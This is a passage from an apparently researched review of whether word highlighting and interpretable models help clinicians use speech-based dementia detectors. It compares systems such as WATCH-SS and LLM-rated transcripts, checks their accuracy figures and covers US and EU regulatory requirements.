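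The tasks also differ. People needed only about 17 seconds to read and judge a beer review, and a clinical note contains facts that a neurologist can assess. A vague phrase in a transcript is much weaker evidence, so highlights may help less with transcripts than with notes.

None of these experiments had clinicians diagnose patients from speech transcripts with highlights. The closest is the study by Ford and colleagues, in which neurologists judged seizure transcripts without seeing GPT-4's answers or highlights. The neurologists agreed only modestly with one another (kappa 0.34), so a transcript experiment with two or three readers could give a very different result if repeated with different readers. Such an experiment would need dozens of readers, each randomly assigned to see the transcript alone, with a prediction and its confidence, or with the same prediction and highlights. It would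 also have to include patients whom the detector had misclassified, which the physicians' review of the SpeechCARE reports did not.

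## Whether highlighting lessens dependence on a black-box model

Dependence on a black-box model can mean opacity, where the diagnosis comes from a calculation nobody can follow, or deference, where a clinician accepts the diagnosis because the software gave it.

The network is as opaque with highlighting as without it. It computes the 62% probability of dementia for the invented patient with three utterances in the same way whether the display is on or off. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a 2021 critique by Babic and colleagues, who point out that even with an explanation, the black box's opaque function "remains the basis for the AI/ML decisions". They also warn of "ersatz understanding", the false impression that one now knows how the model works.

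Deference can rise or fall. A clinician might reject a diagnosis because the highlighted words are irrelevant, or accept a wrong one because they sound like symptoms. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out, a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The useful measure is therefore not how often they accept the output but how well their acceptance tracks its correctness:

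$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{model right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

Suppose clinicians accept 80% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones without highlights. With highlights, they accept 90% and 65%. They trust the model more, but $D$ has dropped from 30 points to 25. In the experiments that separated the two effects, adding highlights to a prediction changed readers' accuracy by only a point or two, so there is little sign that highlights improve $D$ much.

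### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models, whose predictions a person can read and recompute, instead of explaining opaque ones. She gives five reasons, which don't all apply equally well to speech.

Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised measurements, simple and complex models often perform about equally. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and she gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. To get such measurements from a recording, someone must first turn it into named quantities, such as the rate of pauses, and the model can't use anything those quantities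 leave out. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she thinks some forms can be built in without losing accuracy.

Her next reason is that explanations of black boxes can't be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, users don't know which explanations belong to the other 10%. This is a good argument against using a simple substitute to explain a whole network, but it doesn't rule out exact statements about one patient. "Without utterance B, the estimate falls from 62% to 57%" is a true but incomplete description of the invented model.

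Rudin's third complaint is that these explanations are incomplete. She shows heatmaps of a photograph that look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The heatmaps show where the network responds but not what it does with that part of the picture. Likewise, a highlight on "cookies" doesn't show whether the model responded to the word itself, its repetition or the vague phrase beside it.

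The fourth reason seems especially relevant to medicine. Clinicians often know things that are not in the model's data, and a black box gives them no way to combine the two. A neurologist might know that her patient had left his hearing aid at home, but she can't tell whether the detector has already responded to the effects of poor hearing, or how far to adjust its estimate. A model that adds up named quantities would show her that it counted long pauses but not hearing, so she could see that the pauses might have another cause. Highlights on the patient's words might show her some of those pauses, but not how much to subtract from the estimate.

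Finally, complicated procedures create more opportunities for mistakes. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries for each person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) contain at least one error. A speech detector needs no typing, but its speech recogniser also makes errors. Adding an explanation gives developers a second procedure to check when something goes wrong.

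Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This would be very useful for speech, where developers rarely publish results for both kinds of model on the same recordings.

### The case against explaining individual diagnoses

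Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a different argument in 2021, that explanations can be useful in general but not for an individual case. To use an explanation for a single patient, a clinician has to decide whether it is sensible. They argued that too often she can't, so she relies on unsupported intuition. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises this argument while defending explanations against seven criticisms.

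Cinà and colleagues reply that whether the objection to case-by-case explanation holds depends on the data. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a highlight over a kidney doesn't show that the network recognised it. A glucose level in a patient's record has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. Transcripts fall between the two. Readers know the word "thing", but a highlight on it doesn't show what the network responded to, and even experts who read entire seizure transcripts often got the diagnosis wrong. The objection therefore still largely holds for speech.

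Cinà and colleagues also point out that doctors already weigh conflicting test results, and that an explanation would be one more thing to weigh. But unlike a blood test, a highlight on a transcript the clinician has already read gives her no new information about the patient, only about the model.

There is less disagreement about whether explanations help developers. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. Rudin, despite her objections to post hoc explanations, thinks one would have exposed an X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. This is plausible for a printed word, and pooled keywords did help to locate the revealing questions in the depression interviews, but background noise is much harder to find this way.

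A separate objection is that medicine needs evidence that a tool works more than it needs an explanation of how. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) attributes one version to London, who argues that doctors often succeed by relying on tested associations without a good causal account. Other critics compare black-box models to effective drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Boge and Mosig answer that London underestimates the epistemic and moral importance of explanation. Cinà and colleagues add that testing a model doesn't rule out explaining it, and that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to recognise when the machine is failing.

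London's side has the better case on whether to use a detector at all, because a hospital would learn more from the detector's sensitivity and specificity on its own patients than from highlighted transcripts. However, those figures hold only for similar patients and recording conditions, and they don't show why performance drops when conditions change. An explanation, or a model simple enough not to need one, could help identify the reason.

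### Predicting from counted signs

Pugh, Hill and colleagues, in *WATCH-SS*, describe a detector that comes close to what Rudin recommends. It works in three stages:

1. Separate detectors search the recording and transcript for fillers, repetitions, wrong words, vague speech and silences.
2. The system turns the findings into summary features, such as the number of fillers divided by the number of words.
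3. A classifier estimates cognitive impairment from these features alone.

Their best classifier was LightGBM, which adds together many small decision trees. Each tree in this version asks only one question, such as whether the filler rate exceeds some value. The trees that ask about the same feature therefore combine into a single curve, and the log-odds are a sum:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

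Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $g_j$ is its curve and $c$ is a constant. Thousands of trees are too many to read one by one, but a developer could print the curves on a page or two. If a transcript contains six fillers in 110 words, the filler rate is 5.5%. If a clinician finds that the speech recogniser inserted one of them by mistake, the rate becomes 5 out of 109, or 4.6%, and she can read the effect of the change off the curve.

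A display for this system would colour the fillers, repetitions and other events that the detectors found. The system bases its result on these events, so no attribution method has to estimate which words mattered. Uncoloured words affect the result only by adding to the length of the transcript or to the distance between events. The main weakness of rationale extraction is that a selector can encode the diagnosis in its choice of words. This system avoids that problem because Pugh and colleagues tuned their detectors to find the signs that transcribers had marked, without using the diagnosis.

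However, the passages are evidence of the named sign only if the detector is right. The table gives the results for the 590 test utterances. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that transcribers had also marked, and the number flagged is calculated from the published rates.

| Sign | Method | Marked by transcribers | Flagged (approx.) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | Keywords | 153 | 152 | 94.1% |
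| Repetition | Matching nearby words | 47 | 81 | 55.7% |
| Wrong words | BERT | 25 | 365 | 4.9% |
| Wrong words | GPT-4o | 25 | 150 | 10.7% |
| Vague speech | Keywords | 8 | 220 | 3.2% |
| Vague speech | GPT-4o | 8 | 115 | 6.1% |

The filler detector works well. The keyword search for vague speech found seven of the eight marked utterances but also flagged about 213 others, more than a third of everything the patients and controls said. A clinician who saw all of these labelled "vague speech" would soon stop believing the label. Pugh and colleagues note that the transcribers' marks were subjective and very sparse, so the true precision is probably higher. Even so, the classifier may have learned from something like the frequency of "it" and "that", which is a real property of the transcript but not the same as vagueness.

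A readable model can also depend on a shortcut. WATCH-SS counts any sound below a fixed volume as silence, so it will tend to measure less silence in a noisy recording than in a quiet one from an equally hesitant speaker. The curve for silence would look clinically sensible even if some of its effect came from background noise.

On the ADReSS test set, the system had an AUC of 80%. On 24 recordings of real clinic visits, the AUC was 63.2% (confidence interval 42.7% to 82.9%, which includes the 50% expected by chance). Pugh and colleagues suggest that patients' short, fragmented answers during a visit contain too little speech to analyse.

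### Features that only seem readable

Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026), in *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, go further towards simplicity. Their model, an ElasticNet logistic regression, started with 43 features of a Cookie Theft description and kept eight. Each $z$ is a feature's distance from its average, in standard deviations:

$$\begin{aligned}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b &- 0.30\,z_{\text{pauses}} + 0.30\,z_{\text{nouns}} - 0.25\,z_{\text{adverbs}} \\ &+ 0.22\,z_{\text{drift}} + 0.18\,z_{\text{concise}} + 0.15\,z_{\text{uncertain}} \\ &+ 0.12\,z_{\text{family}} - 0.10\,z_{\text{detailed}}\end{aligned}$$

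where $b$ is a constant. Anyone could do this sum by hand. But only the first three features are simple counts or rates. The other five come from a transformer, which turns the transcript into 384 numbers. A mathematical compression reduces these to 30 "semantic axes", of which the model uses five. Mekulu and colleagues then named the axes by looking at their keywords and their correlations with ordinary measures.

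The axis labeled "Drift and Hesitation" correlates at 0.34 with pronoun use and 0.25 with pause rate. Neither measure accounts for more than about 12% of the variation in the axis (the square of 0.34), so most of what the axis captures has no clear interpretation. An axis also depends on the whole transcript, so highlighting the words behind a high "drift" score would require an attribution method to trace the score back through the transformer, which would bring back all the problems of post hoc explanation.

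The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret. If a positive weight raises the estimate of dementia, then more pauses lower it, while more nouns and "Concise Scene-Setting" raise it, the opposite of what one would expect. If a positive weight points to health instead, then "Drift and Hesitation" and "Uncertain Action" count as signs of health. Weights can change sign when features overlap, so this may not be an error, but a clinician would need an explanation. The problem is at least visible because the model is simple, and it could easily go unnoticed in a deep network.

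Mekulu and colleagues say the model's AUC of 0.858 exceeds that of the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), which they put at about 0.79. Among their own participants, however, MMSE scores averaged 19.9 for patients and 29.1 for healthy people, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 1.1. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the MMSE would separate these groups with an AUC of about 0.98, though it may also have contributed to the diagnoses. The model's reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 65% are probably optimistic too, because the researchers chose the cut-off on the test set.

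Another model uses features with ordinary meanings but combines them in a way nobody could follow. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, calculated 100 language features, such as the rates of pronouns and fillers, and trained a random forest of 50 decision trees. Each tree can make up to 16 comparisons in sequence, so a single result may depend on up to 800. They used SHAP to explain the model. A clinician can then see that pronouns raised the estimate, which is easier to understand than a vector, but the explanation is still post hoc.

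The table shows how the forest performed, in percent:

| Recordings | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo test set | 71 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Lu corpus | 54 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 84.6 |
| Retirement homes (pilot) | 22 | 70.0 | 52.5 | 65.4 |

In the retirement homes, the model wrongly flagged nearly half of the healthy people. There were only eight of them, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. The published interval of 39.3% to 65.7% measures variation across ten retrainings of the model, not the uncertainty from sampling only eight people. The pilot also differed in that eight participants spoke Spanish, which GPT-4o translated before the analysis, and an MMSE cut-off replaced a diagnosis. Still, using readable features did not keep the model accurate in a new setting.

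Lima and colleagues analysed the whole transcript, including the examiner's words, because software could not reliably separate the two speakers. This hardly changed the features, with an average correlation of 0.98. But examiners spoke relatively more when participants had worse cognition, so some of the forest's evidence could come from the examiner's words, as it did in the depression interviews.

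One of their additions might reduce deference to the model more directly than an explanation would. They sorted estimates into green (up to 45%), amber (45% to 65%) and red (above 65%), and treated amber as uncertain. An amber result means the clinician should not rely on the model for that patient, and she can follow that advice without knowing how the model works. With amber results excluded, specificity among the test speakers rose to 96.7% and sensitivity fell to 67.6%. In the retirement homes, specificity rose to 73.5% and sensitivity fell to 53.0%.

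### When a neural network finds the signs

Keyword searches are poor at finding signs that depend on context, so developers are using language models to find them. This may bring back reliance on a black-box model, depending largely on which decisions are left to the language model.

If GPT-4o flags a word as wrong, nobody can follow how it reached that decision, but a clinician can read the sentence and judge for herself. For example, a patient who calls the stool a "chair" has probably used the wrong word. The steps after the flagging can also be inspected. However, the clinician would have to read the full transcript to find errors that the model missed.

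Broader judgements are harder to check. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) had language models rate each Cookie Theft description from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven abilities, such as using pronouns clearly and putting events in a logical order. The models also quoted the transcript to explain each rating. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicted dementia from the seven ratings.

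This system classified 85% of the ADReSS test speakers correctly using ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier is easy to inspect because it has only $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible inputs. A developer could list its output for every one, and a clinician could look up whether the classification would change if a rating of 2 became a 1. The ratings are the opaque part. Claude produces both the ratings and the quoted passages, but nothing calculates a rating from the passages. Removing a filler in WATCH-SS changes the count, whereas a rating in this system might stay the same if the patient had never said the quoted words.

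Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed Claude's output for ten transcripts and agreed with it fairly well on average, at 3.99 out of 5. Their objections show how a clearly named rating can mislead:

- Claude treated informal forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment.
- It marked speakers down for not describing what the people in the picture were thinking, although the task doesn't ask for this. Healthy people averaged 1.48 out of 3 on that scale.
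- It was sometimes too lenient about confused causes and sequences of events.

A clinician could catch the first mistake from the quotation if she knew how the patient normally speaks. The second is harder to catch because the evidence is something the patient didn't say. The ratings were also only moderately repeatable. For people who were recorded twice and had the same diagnosis each time, Claude's scores had intraclass correlations of 0.41 to 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement between visits.

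Xu and colleagues could not send a second, private set of patient recordings to the commercial models, so they used a small LLaMA model on their own computer. Even after extra training, that model barely distinguished patients from healthy people. A hospital with similar privacy rules may have to use a weak rater or go without one.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Most of these figures come from different recordings, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The closest comparison is between results on the 48 ADReSS test speakers. The figures are percentages.

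| System | Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luz and colleagues | Weighted sum of 34 measures | 75.0 | – |
| Pugh and colleagues | Summary of five kinds of sign | – | 80 |
| Xu and colleagues | Seven ratings by a language model | 85 | – |
| Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde | BERT, filling in a blank | 82.9 | 87.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Speech language model | 89.5 | 93.6 |

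On these speakers, the models whose output a person could recompute did worst. The 14-point gap in AUC between WATCH-SS and Wang and colleagues' system is large, although with only 48 people the interval for WATCH-SS runs from 68 to 90. Xu and colleagues' system did about as well as one BERT model, though they acknowledge that others have done better.

Lima and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of model on the same data. A neural network that used 1,536 numbers from a GPT model had a validation AUC of 87.5%, compared with 83.5% for the forest. The standard deviations across validation rounds were 7.7 and 8.9 points, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the Lu corpus, the forest's figures imply a macro-F1 of about 0.77, slightly above the best result of 0.745 that Sun and colleagues reported for a nearly identical set. On the Pitt descriptions,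 the ElasticNet's AUC of 0.858 was close to the 0.878 of the transformer that Smaili and colleagues trained, though the test speakers probably differed.

Rudin's claim that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy has some support for models with readable inputs, but much less for models a person can follow from start to finish. The systems that came closest to the neural networks in accuracy used a random forest, transformer axes or a language model's ratings.

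### What the law asks for

United States regulation includes a test close to whether a clinician can check the evidence. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks developers to disclose the type of algorithm, its limitations and the evidence that it works.

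Highlighting alone would probably not meet this condition, because a neurologist can review the words but not the calculation that turned them into a probability of 62%. WATCH-SS is more likely to meet it, since the neurologist could check the counts and read the curves. The condition also concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. A clinician who could review the basis for a result but never does may still defer to the model completely.

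Highlighting may not affect whether many speech detectors are exempt, because the exemption excludes software that analyses a signal from a signal acquisition system. The Act doesn't mention speech, but this exclusion probably covers a program that measures pauses and pitch in a recording made for diagnosis. The program would then count as a medical device however well it explained its results. A program that receives only a written transcript has a stronger case for exemption.

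The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which generally include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. These systems must be designed so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee them must be able to understand their limitations, override them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Act therefore addresses opacity and over-reliance separately. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A detector sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

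The AI Act does not set a test for whether an explanation is faithful. Rudin found the same gap in the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. She notes that if a company has to explain such a decision, it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A developer could therefore add highlights to help users interpret a detector without first showing that the detector used the highlighted words, for example with a deletion test.
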